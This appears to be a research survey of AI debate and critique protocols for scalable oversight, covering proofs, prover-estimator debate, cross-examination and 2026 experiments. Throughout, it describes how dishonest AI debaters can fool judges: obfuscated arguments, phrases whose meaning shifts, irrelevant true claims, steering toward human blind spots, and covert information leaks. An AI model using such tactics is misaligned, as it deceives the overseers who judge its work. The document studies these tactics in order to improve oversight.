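A judge gains little by choosing at random which bits to read. Suppose two inputs differ in one bit and have opposite answers. On either input, the dishonest debater can write what an honest debater would have written on the other, so the two debates produce identical transcripts. The judge can then tell the inputs apart only by reading the bit that differs. A judge who reads fewer than log₂(*n*) − 3 bits misses that bit for at least seven pairs in eight and gives both inputs the same verdict, so it errs at least 7/16 of the time. If the judge may err no more than a third of the time, randomness therefore lowers the minimum number of bits it must read by at most three.

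### Limited debaters and raters who disagree

These proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so the honest side might need a calculation that no real system could finish in order to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had already shown how to avoid this when a calculation is short enough to write out in full. If it takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, only slightly more than running the calculation once, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. An honest attacker runs the same calculation and points to the first step where its transcript differs from the opponent's. The transcripts agree up to that step, so the opponent's version of it must be false.

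The steps can include questions of human judgement. During training, the debaters predict from their own knowledge how people would answer them, and only the judge asks real people, as part of its check. The number of answers the judge needs from people does not grow with the length of the calculation.

People disagree, however, so the 2023 paper also has a protocol for noisy judgement. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions say to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The defender states the probability that a rater would see a clear flaw in a given study, say 75%. The debaters then jointly draw a random number, which neither can rig, to decide whether the study is left out. If the attacker disputes the 75%, the judge asks human raters, and the defender wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough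 to 75%.

The number of ratings depends on *K*, a measure of how strongly the final answer responds to small shifts in the raters' opinions. With *K* = 1, moving every probability by one percentage point moves the chance of a final "yes" by no more than one point. In the proof, *d* = 150*K*, and the protocol collects 192*d*² ln 100 ratings and allows an error of 1/(4*d*). For *K* = 1, that means about 20 million ratings and an allowed error of 0.17 percentage points for one disputed step. A tighter proof could probably reduce these figures. But the number of ratings grows with the square of *K*, and *K* can be as large as the number of steps when the conclusion needs every step to hold, so the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

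The tolerance also lets debaters reveal unrelated information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a debater that shifts its stated probabilities too slightly to affect the verdict, and uses the shifts to reveal something about an unrelated question. The amount it reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The defender also has to write a great deal, very little of which the judge reads. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the defender has to write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. For a piece of software, this means documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

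### What arguments in ordinary language lack

The proofs assume that the judge can check each step separately, that the opponent finds the false step, that the judge reads that step correctly, and that the judging rule is fixed and known to both debaters. A computer calculation can satisfy all four assumptions. An argument in ordinary language rarely has steps that can be checked separately or a judging rule that anyone could write down. Whether the opponent finds the flaw and the judge recognises it varies from case to case.

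The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge the steps of an ordinary argument separately. Experts made true and false claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert and supported them with subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against the claims. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. The judges disagreed widely, so the outcome depended on how Ought combined their estimates. Under the most favourable rule, which Ought chose after seeing the results, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Under two other rules, only 60% of the claims that passed were true.

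One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which looked convincing in isolation. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread across the review and would not fit into a short quotation. Judges also failed to notice when part of a claim had no support, which happened with eight of the nine false claims that passed under one of the rules. Ought's attackers could only quote the review, so they could not say what was missing. An attacker who could explain the gap might have done better, but no single passage would prove it, and the judge would have to read the surrounding text to confirm it.

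An opponent also does not always find the false step. Two copies of one model may miss the same errors, and some arguments contain flaws that neither debater can locate. The 2026 theorems rule this out by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with realistic limits as an open problem.

Even if the opponent finds the step, the judge may misread it. Random mistakes are manageable because several people can check the same step. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, and UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains why they matter even when they are rare. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. The debaters choose which questions reach the judge, so training could teach them to steer every dispute into the other 1%. An engineer who reliably misunderstands how the backup timer handles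 a low battery would then keep getting questions about low batteries.

UK AISI proposes letting the attacker overwrite the human answers to a small share of questions, such as 1%. The defender then wins only if its argument would survive people being wrong about any 1% of questions. But someone has to decide which set of questions the 1% is taken from. If it is the questions people normally meet, trained debaters may end up asking almost only questions from that 1%. If it is the questions that arise in debates, nobody knows whether people are wrong about as few as 1% of them.

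The assumption that the judge follows a fixed and known rule fails almost completely for a human. To reduce the judge's work, the defender has to write out the judge's reasoning step by step, and nobody can do this for an engineer deciding whether a pump is safe. The 2023 protocol requires less, because it can treat a person's answer as a single step without explaining how the person reached it. It still requires agreed instructions for which questions to ask and how to combine the answers into a verdict.

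### When random checks are enough

A judge can manage without a pointer if a false conclusion requires many false steps. In an example adapted from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a claim counts as true if at least 50 of 99 published papers are sound and support it. An AI system lists the papers that it says meet this standard. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers can meet it, so a list of 66 must contain at least 17 false entries, but a list of 50 may contain only one.

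| Argument | Fewest false steps behind a false conclusion | Chance that one random check finds one | Chance with 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 steps, all needed | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| 50 of 99 papers listed | 1 of 50 | 2% | 40% |
| 66 of 99 papers listed | 17 of 66 | 26% | over 99% |

The protocol in that paper gives the attacker two options, neither of which requires knowing which claim is false. The attacker can show that the argument is too sensitive, meaning that a few errors could overturn it, and the defender then loses at once. Otherwise, the attacker picks a supporting claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

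Repeated sampling can still require many debates. If each claim rests on 99 others through four layers, and the attacker has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each layer, a single debate reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability 1/256. Catching the defender 95% of the time would take about 770 debates, compared with 96 million claims at the bottom layer. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it has access only to people's judgements and not to how they reach them.

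The judge may not need a second debater when an argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion would still hold if some of the evidence were wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate depends on two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and they design protocols that use a single AI system. If a conclusion would still hold with errors in 5% of the human answers behind it, the AI system has to falsify more than 5% of them to change the conclusion, and a judge who checks 60 answers at random will find a false one at least 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to establish that the AI system asked the right questions. But when a conclusion depends on every answer, a judge with only one AI system to question has to check them all.

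Extra checks can also make a judge who makes mistakes more likely to reject a true claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a single AI system and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. If the person gets each check right 98% of the time, the probability that a true claim survives may be as low as 67% after 20 checks and 30% after 60. Splitting one big check into many small ones therefore helps only if each small check is much easier to get right.

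The pump's safety analysis is a fragile argument, because a single unguarded gap in the sensor readings could cause an overdose even if the other 199 pages are sound. Random checks would probably miss the gap, so the engineer has to rely on an attacker who can find it.

### When the judge chooses what to check

A judge who isn't told where to check will probably pick the claims that look important rather than check at random. An experiment in April 2026 suggests that a few such checks can be worse than none. It used 106 questions about three invented continents, each described in a page covering its politics and history. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, had the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, either the same model or a version with 8 billion parameters, saw only the debate, but it could ask a helper model whether the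 description supported a particular assertion. The helper had the description and was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The dishonest debater won this often:

| Checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure for up to five checks comes from 318 debates, three per question. Two checks raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 30, a rise too large to be chance. The smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6% to 21.4% with one check, which could easily be chance, and to 26.1% with two, which is harder to attribute to chance.

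The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. If the true error rate had stayed at 1.9%, 39 debates without a mistake would still happen 47% of the time. Even at the 5.3% seen with five checks, it would happen 12% of the time. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that 20 checks are better than five, and no evidence that they are better than none.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from a misleading "no" from the helper. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it. The helper answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", and the judge then distrusted the honest debater, whose claim was essentially right.

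The smaller judge usually failed in a different way. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. When the helper confirmed the claim, the judge took this as a sign that the debater's whole case was sound. The larger judge did this less often, which suggests that stronger judges may largely avoid it. But a dishonest debater trained against such a judge would learn to scatter true, easily checked facts through its argument.

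Both judges chose what to check, and choosing well requires knowing which claims the answer depends on. Under cross-examination, the opponent chooses instead, and the outcome of the debate depends on its choice. A dishonest defender gains nothing from padding its argument with true but irrelevant facts, because an honest attacker won't point to them. An appellant also directs the court to particular errors, but can lose on one point and still win the appeal on another.

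Letting the opponent choose which point to check does not prevent the misleading "no", and could make it more harmful. If one false step loses the debate, a dishonest attacker can search a long and basically correct argument for a careless phrase such as "without dispute", and win by pointing to it. Every false step in a calculation is a real error, but many false statements in ordinary language don't affect the conclusion. The judge could require the attacker to show that correcting the phrase would change the answer, but would then have to understand how the rest of the argument depends on that phrase.

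## Narrowing a dispute to one claim

A judge who rules on a single phrase has to know whether the rest of the argument depends on it. One solution is to make the debaters narrow the dispute, round by round, until a single small claim decides the outcome. A team at OpenAI tried this with human debaters in 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules the team arrived at and the problems that led to them.

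### Why free-form debate failed

The debaters stood in for AI experts, and the judge for a person supervising them. One debater gave honest arguments for the right answer to a puzzle from the book *Thinking Physics*, and the other defended a wrong answer. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the cube melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water with or without a bubble.)

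The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. It preferred this target to a statistical comparison with judges who read no debate, partly because the target was quicker to measure. The team also wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small average gain would not show.

At first the debaters took turns writing free text, but these debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them and could interact with the debaters. One reason was that debaters evaded questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, and the dishonest side replied by asking what that meant and adding a question of its own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions had been answered, and both sides tended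 to repeat their most appealing point in slightly different words.

Dishonest debaters also controlled how the debate was framed by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making statements that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest side seemed to do worse when it spent the debate attacking this framing than when it presented its own explanation.

### The 2020 rules

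The new rules replaced free text with rounds. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it:

1. Both debaters write a supporting argument of two to four claims at the same time. Each has 250 characters for the argument and the statement it supports.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, with 250 characters for all their objections together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
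4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.

The debate ends when no challenged objection is left or when it reaches a fixed depth limit. The judge then decides whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The AI system that wins this round wins the debate, and the judge uses the earlier rounds only as context.

A round is about 1,000 characters, or 170 words, so a judge could read ten rounds in under seven minutes. If every claim rests on four others, ten rounds narrow the dispute to one claim out of more than a million. Both debaters have to present their own case, which makes it harder for either to dictate the framework.

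Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

The dishonest debater can support the first claim by saying that there are five primes up to 10 and four more from 11 to 20. The count of four is correct, so the honest debater objects to the count of five. The dishonest debater then has to divide the range up to 10, and the error ends up in the count for 6 to 10. The judge only has to check those five numbers to see that 7 is the only prime among them, without counting all the primes up to 20.

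The rules did not specify who picks the objection for the next round. The team cautiously let the malicious debater pick, so that an honest win would not depend on a lucky choice of objection. In principle, this should not hurt an honest debater, because it raises only valid objections and challenges only invalid ones. In the primes debate, the dishonest debater would like to discuss the numbers between 10 and 20, where its count is right, but it can't pick that range because the honest debater has raised no objection to it.

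In real training, nobody knows which debater is malicious, so another rule is needed for choosing the branch. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) describes a version in which a randomly picked debater chooses. A dishonest debater could then stall by returning to the same question whenever its turn came, so a debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses a branch.

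The judge also assumes that at least one debater is completely honest. It can therefore accept anything both sides agree on, and look for signs of a lie instead of weighing two whole cases. But early in training both debaters may be lying. If the judge reliably rewards only perfect honesty, a debater that becomes slightly more honest may gain nothing.

Barnes and colleagues were also unsure what a concession should mean. They told judges to assume that a conceded objection was probably right, but thought this was probably a mistake because debaters concede and object for tactical reasons. For example, a debater with a 10% chance of winning does better by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success.

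### Phrases that change their meaning

Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a worse problem. A debater often cannot define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters (about 40 words), and a dishonest debater can change what a phrase means from one round to the next.

This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The argument sounds reasonable because "the iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. Some invented figures show the difference:

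| | Water displaced by the ice | Water displaced by the air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air escapes | 70 litres | 20 litres | 90 litres |
| After the air escapes | 90 litres | 0 litres | 90 litres |

Each step of the debater's argument is true under one meaning of "the iceberg", but no single meaning makes both steps true. If the opponent disputes that the displacement rises, the debater can say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, whose displacement rises from 70 to 90 litres. If the opponent disputes that the tub overflows, the debater can switch to the ice and air together, since a rise in their total displacement would raise the water level.

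The judge can't simply rule against an ambiguous debater, because the honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will be ambiguous too. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably, even with a concept as familiar as volume. A tight length limit therefore helps the side that benefits from vagueness.

Their remedy was cross-examination, which here means questioning an earlier copy of the opponent. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy a question and get an answer, each up to 200 characters long. The copy has no information about which branch the debate has taken since, so it can't tailor its answer to the current dispute.

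In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks a copy whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy says the displacement includes only the ice, the honest side attacks the step from that displacement to the overflow. If the copy includes the air, the honest side attacks the claim that the displacement rises. If different copies give different answers, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it uses the judge's time only when a debater quotes an answer.

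The rules allow a debater to ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to quote. This helps expose inconsistency, but a dishonest questioner can also use it against an honest opponent. If the honest debater's copies answer clearly 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will be bad. The judge would need to see all ten answers, or at least know how many were bad, to tell a slip from a deliberate evasion.

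In theory, cross-examination extends debate from the problems in PSPACE to those in NEXP, a class believed to be much larger, in which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. Suppose a calculation uses so much memory that its state at a single moment would not fit into the transcript. Without cross-examination, a dishonest debater can describe the halfway state so vaguely that nobody can show which half contains the error. With it, the opponent can ask copies of that debater for individual bits of the state. If the copies don't know how the debate has gone, they must either stick to one version of the calculation or contradict each other.

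The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict how each other's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that training could settle on. A debater does best if its own copies all give the same answer and its opponent can't predict that answer, which is hard when the opponent is also a copy.

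### When nobody can find the flaw

Cross-examination can expose a debater that changes its story, but not an error that neither side can locate. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about two water pipes in which Barnes argued both sides. Arguing for the wrong answer, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to claim that one pipe squirts further than the other. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction it would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But she could not find the faulty step.

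In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the few false steps behind it are lost among many true ones. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has prime factors without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there is no factor below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which without finding a factor. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again. Even if only one half is wrong each time, the honest debater will guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

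The same trick works in ordinary logic. To argue for a false conclusion *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false, and if *A* is false, the first claim is false. The debater can split each claim again, using a new statement each time. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and the method works even if nobody knows which one it is.

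As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments could look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

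At that point the judge learns very little from the fact that nobody has shown a flaw. Suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and the attacker finds nothing wrong with it. How much this should reassure the judge depends on how often the attacker finds a flaw that exists:

| Chance of finding an existing flaw | Chance that the argument is sound if the attacker finds none |
|---|---|
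| 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 50.03% |

In the last row, one of a thousand steps is false and the attacker can check only one. The judge usually can't tell which row applies. An honest attacker facing an obfuscated argument and a dishonest attacker facing a sound one can both say that there must be an error somewhere but it is too hard to find. With RSA-2048, the honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in a primality proof are easier to find than the number's factors. Barnes and Christiano saw no similar solution for the physics questions.

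Debaters often cannot write out a whole argument for a model to check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be far too long for an AI system to write, even if the system's own calculation is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with realistic computing power can establish little beyond what they could write out for someone to check. This excludes much of what experts know. For example, a physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of long experience with similar problems, yet be unable to give a layperson a checkable argument that justifies the same confidence.

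### Prover-estimator debate

Under the OpenAI rules, an attacker who can't point to a false claim loses. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, reverses this. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator only has to say how likely the supporting claims are to be true. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
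2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule turns the results into an answer to the question. The prover gains if the estimator's earlier probability missed this answer in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it missed in the other direction.
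5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. For example, suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 40% and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, the prover gains 0.3 on average, before weighting for the round. If they also imply 40%, the prover gains nothing. In the last round, the prover gains 0.6 if the person finds the claim true. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw using the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

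Suppose the prover uses an obfuscated argument that needs all ten of its subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 90%, while the conclusion has a probability of zero. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. If it picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, for an average of zero.

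But a dishonest estimator can use the same numbers against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can pretend that one is false by giving each a 90% probability of being true. The honest prover can then expose an error of only ten percentage points in any subclaim, although the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

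An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, so 5% doubt about each subclaim can produce up to 50% doubt about the conclusion. The earlier list of 66 papers out of 99 has a ρ of about 4, because about a quarter of the 66 must be false before the majority disappears. In that case, 5% doubt about each paper produces at most about 20% doubt about the conclusion. The protocol makes each round count ρ times as much as the one before, so an estimator caught late in the debate loses more than it gained by lying earlier.

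### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results for a debate with *d* levels of subclaims. An honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. For any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The second result holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. So if honest, stable arguments exist for almost all questions, the prover does best by answering almost all of them correctly. The proof also assumes that the people who judge the final subclaims are right.

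The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular question. It also assumes that training keeps the estimator close to its best response to the prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. It constructs the estimator by correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computing to obtain. The bound on the estimator's size also grows steeply with the number of subclaims, increasing by a factor of about 655,000 between four subclaims and ten. This is a problem for an argument like the list of papers, which would have 99 subclaims.

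The reward for honesty can also be tiny. With ρ = 4 and four levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/1,024, and training has to detect it among random variation. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

For some true answers, the prover can't find a stable argument, so it loses even if it knows that it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because the protocol can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones. The infusion pump's safety analysis is unstable, so an honest prover would need a different argument to defend the pump, perhaps one based on several independent safeguards. Proofs of mathematical subclaims often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

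### Extensions and tests in 2026

In the October 2026 protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the attacker picks a supporting claim at random. The protocol works for the same stable problems without an estimator, and its guarantees are stronger. An honest attacker has a known minimum chance of catching the prover on every question, not just on average, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does. An honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the number of subclaims, so the protocol can handle an argument based on 99 papers.

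In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate, which they describe as the first full test of the protocol. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. The estimator's accuracy with the smallest model stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities showed no consistent improvement. The prover barely changed during training, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%.

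Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn, rather than to scale alone. Their experiment can't really establish this, because it doesn't test the incentives when models fail to break a question into relevant subclaims. They also trained the estimator directly on the stronger models' verdicts about each subclaim, whereas the protocol rewards it only through the prover's losses. The debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the results don't show whether the protocol works against obfuscated arguments.

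Experiments with stronger models give some support for longer debates, though not specifically for this protocol. *debate with self play best of n optimization* used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters, with weaker models as judges, on programming, puzzles and formal mathematics. Selecting the proposer's outputs for the judge's approval sometimes led to answers that exploited the judge's mistakes, and adding rounds reduced this. Optimising the critic as well, instead of keeping it fixed, made no measurable difference. This would be a problem if it also held for prover-estimator debate, because the theory relies on an estimator that keeps adapting to the prover.

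## Critiques that point to flaws in long work

The protocols for narrowing a dispute take several rounds to reach one small claim. A critique is meant to reach one in a single step. The critic reads the whole work and names a flaw, and the judge then has to decide only whether that flaw is real and whether it matters, rather than whether 200 pages of safety analysis are sound.

For the infusion pump, a critic might usefully object that page 143 assumes the flow sensor reports at least once a second, but page 12 of the sensor manual allows gaps of two seconds. The critic could add that the pump keeps its last dose rate during a gap, which could cause an overdose, and that a simulator run with a two-second gap would show this. This gives the engineer a location, an alleged error, a consequence and a way to check. She needs the location to avoid searching, the consequence to tell an overdose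 from a typing error, and the check to avoid having to trust the critic. Reading three pages around the disputed passages takes her six minutes, compared with 400 for the whole analysis.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires each critique to include a witness, which is evidence of an error that a judge can verify from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample or a failing test. A critic may also object that the work leaves out a step the judge would need. A valid witness proves the answer wrong, but if these critics don't produce one, the answer could still be wrong.

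One test of this method used 352 mathematics questions written by eight models. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, usually agreed with human adjudicators about whether an objection was valid. The method suits mathematics because mathematical errors tend to be confined to one place.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) roughly measures the time saved in industry. Reviewers took about three minutes to check a bug warning when a model explained it, instead of ten, though faster checks are not necessarily more accurate.

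### Early critics of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, some with up to eight critiques from a model. Those with critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without, and took about as long. The models could also recognise some poor summaries without being able to name what was wrong with them, so a critic's failure to name a flaw is weaker evidence that the work is sound than the critic's knowledge would suggest.

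McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs, and trained a critic called CriticGPT on people's ratings of critiques. CriticGPT attached each comment to a quotation from the program. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints.

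Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false and trivial claims. To control this trade, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

*R* + λ*n*,

where *R* is a predicted human rating, *n* is the number of quoted passages and λ sets the reward for length. A larger λ gives a more complete critique with more spurious claims. They did not know which value would be best for training. People who edited CriticGPT's list got a better trade than any λ offered, mostly by deleting comments. The programs were short, however, and the experiments did not cover bugs spread across many lines.

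### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A judge has to accept sound work as well as catch flaws, and Elasky and colleagues measured both in May 2026. The critic first agrees or disagrees with the proposer's answer. Both then write two rounds of speeches, each without seeing the other's speech for that round. The judge, a weaker model, reads the problem, the answer and the exchange, and decides whether the answer is correct. The critic also wins if it agrees with a correct answer, so it has no reason to attack sound work.

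The tasks were 976 programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and must produce an exact grid of coloured cells. The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are correct.

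| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Wrong verdicts, consultancy | Wrong verdicts, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 30.3% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 18.1% | 16.9% |
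| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6% | 22.4% |

The changes in macro-F1 for the last two pairings could easily be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues explain the split by what they call a usable advantage. This requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge to check the critic's objection instead of just repeating it.

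One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes, *n*, and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so with three nodes it would wrongly accept totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the wrong limit, the judge derived the correct one, built a new test and rejected the program.

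The gpt-oss judge behaved differently. In another problem, the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the program contained no such instruction. For its correct verdicts, this judge had done its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% under debate. For the three pairings that gained from debate, the figure under debate was between 91% and 100%. A model labelled this behaviour, and no person checked its labels. In the two unsuccessful pairings, both parts of the condition failed, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

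The gain also depends on how weak the judge is. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because macro-F1 rose by 11 points under consultancy and barely changed under debate. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points. So a critique partly makes up for a judge's lack of ability. Every judge could read everything, so the experiment did not test whether a critique also makes up for a lack of reading time.

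### How much of the exchange the judge needs

Elasky and colleagues also gave judges only the answer and the critic's opening speech. The verdicts matched those from a full debate on 99.2% of questions for Gemini, 94.1% for Claude Opus and 96.3% for the larger Qwen pairing. Accuracy was about the same either way. For the larger Qwen pairing, the short version used about half as many tokens, 30,600 per question instead of 60,300.

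For short work that the judge can examine directly, one good critique therefore seems to be enough. This may not hold for the pump dispute, where the debate adds 300 pages to a 200-page analysis. An objection to a short program contains nearly everything the judge needs to test the objection, but the engineer can't assess the sensor gap until the defender mentions the backup timer. The debates behind this result also had only two rounds of speeches, and nobody had trained the debaters against the judge. Extra rounds did help in the previous section's self-play experiments, which selected answers for the judge's approval.

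In the weakest pairing, the later speeches changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to approval, but the error rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A longer exchange can evidently change a weak judge's verdicts without making them much more accurate.

### Missed flaws and invented flaws

The errors in the full debates differed by task. The middle four columns give percentages of all questions. The last column gives the share of the critic's objections that targeted correct answers, calculated from the published rates.

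| Debaters and task | Judge accepts wrong answer | Judge rejects correct answer | Critic misses flaw | Critic invents flaw | Objections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 8.3% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Claude Opus, puzzles | 18.5% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 8.7% | 3.4% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 13.5% | 3.4% | 17.3% | 3.0% | 17% |
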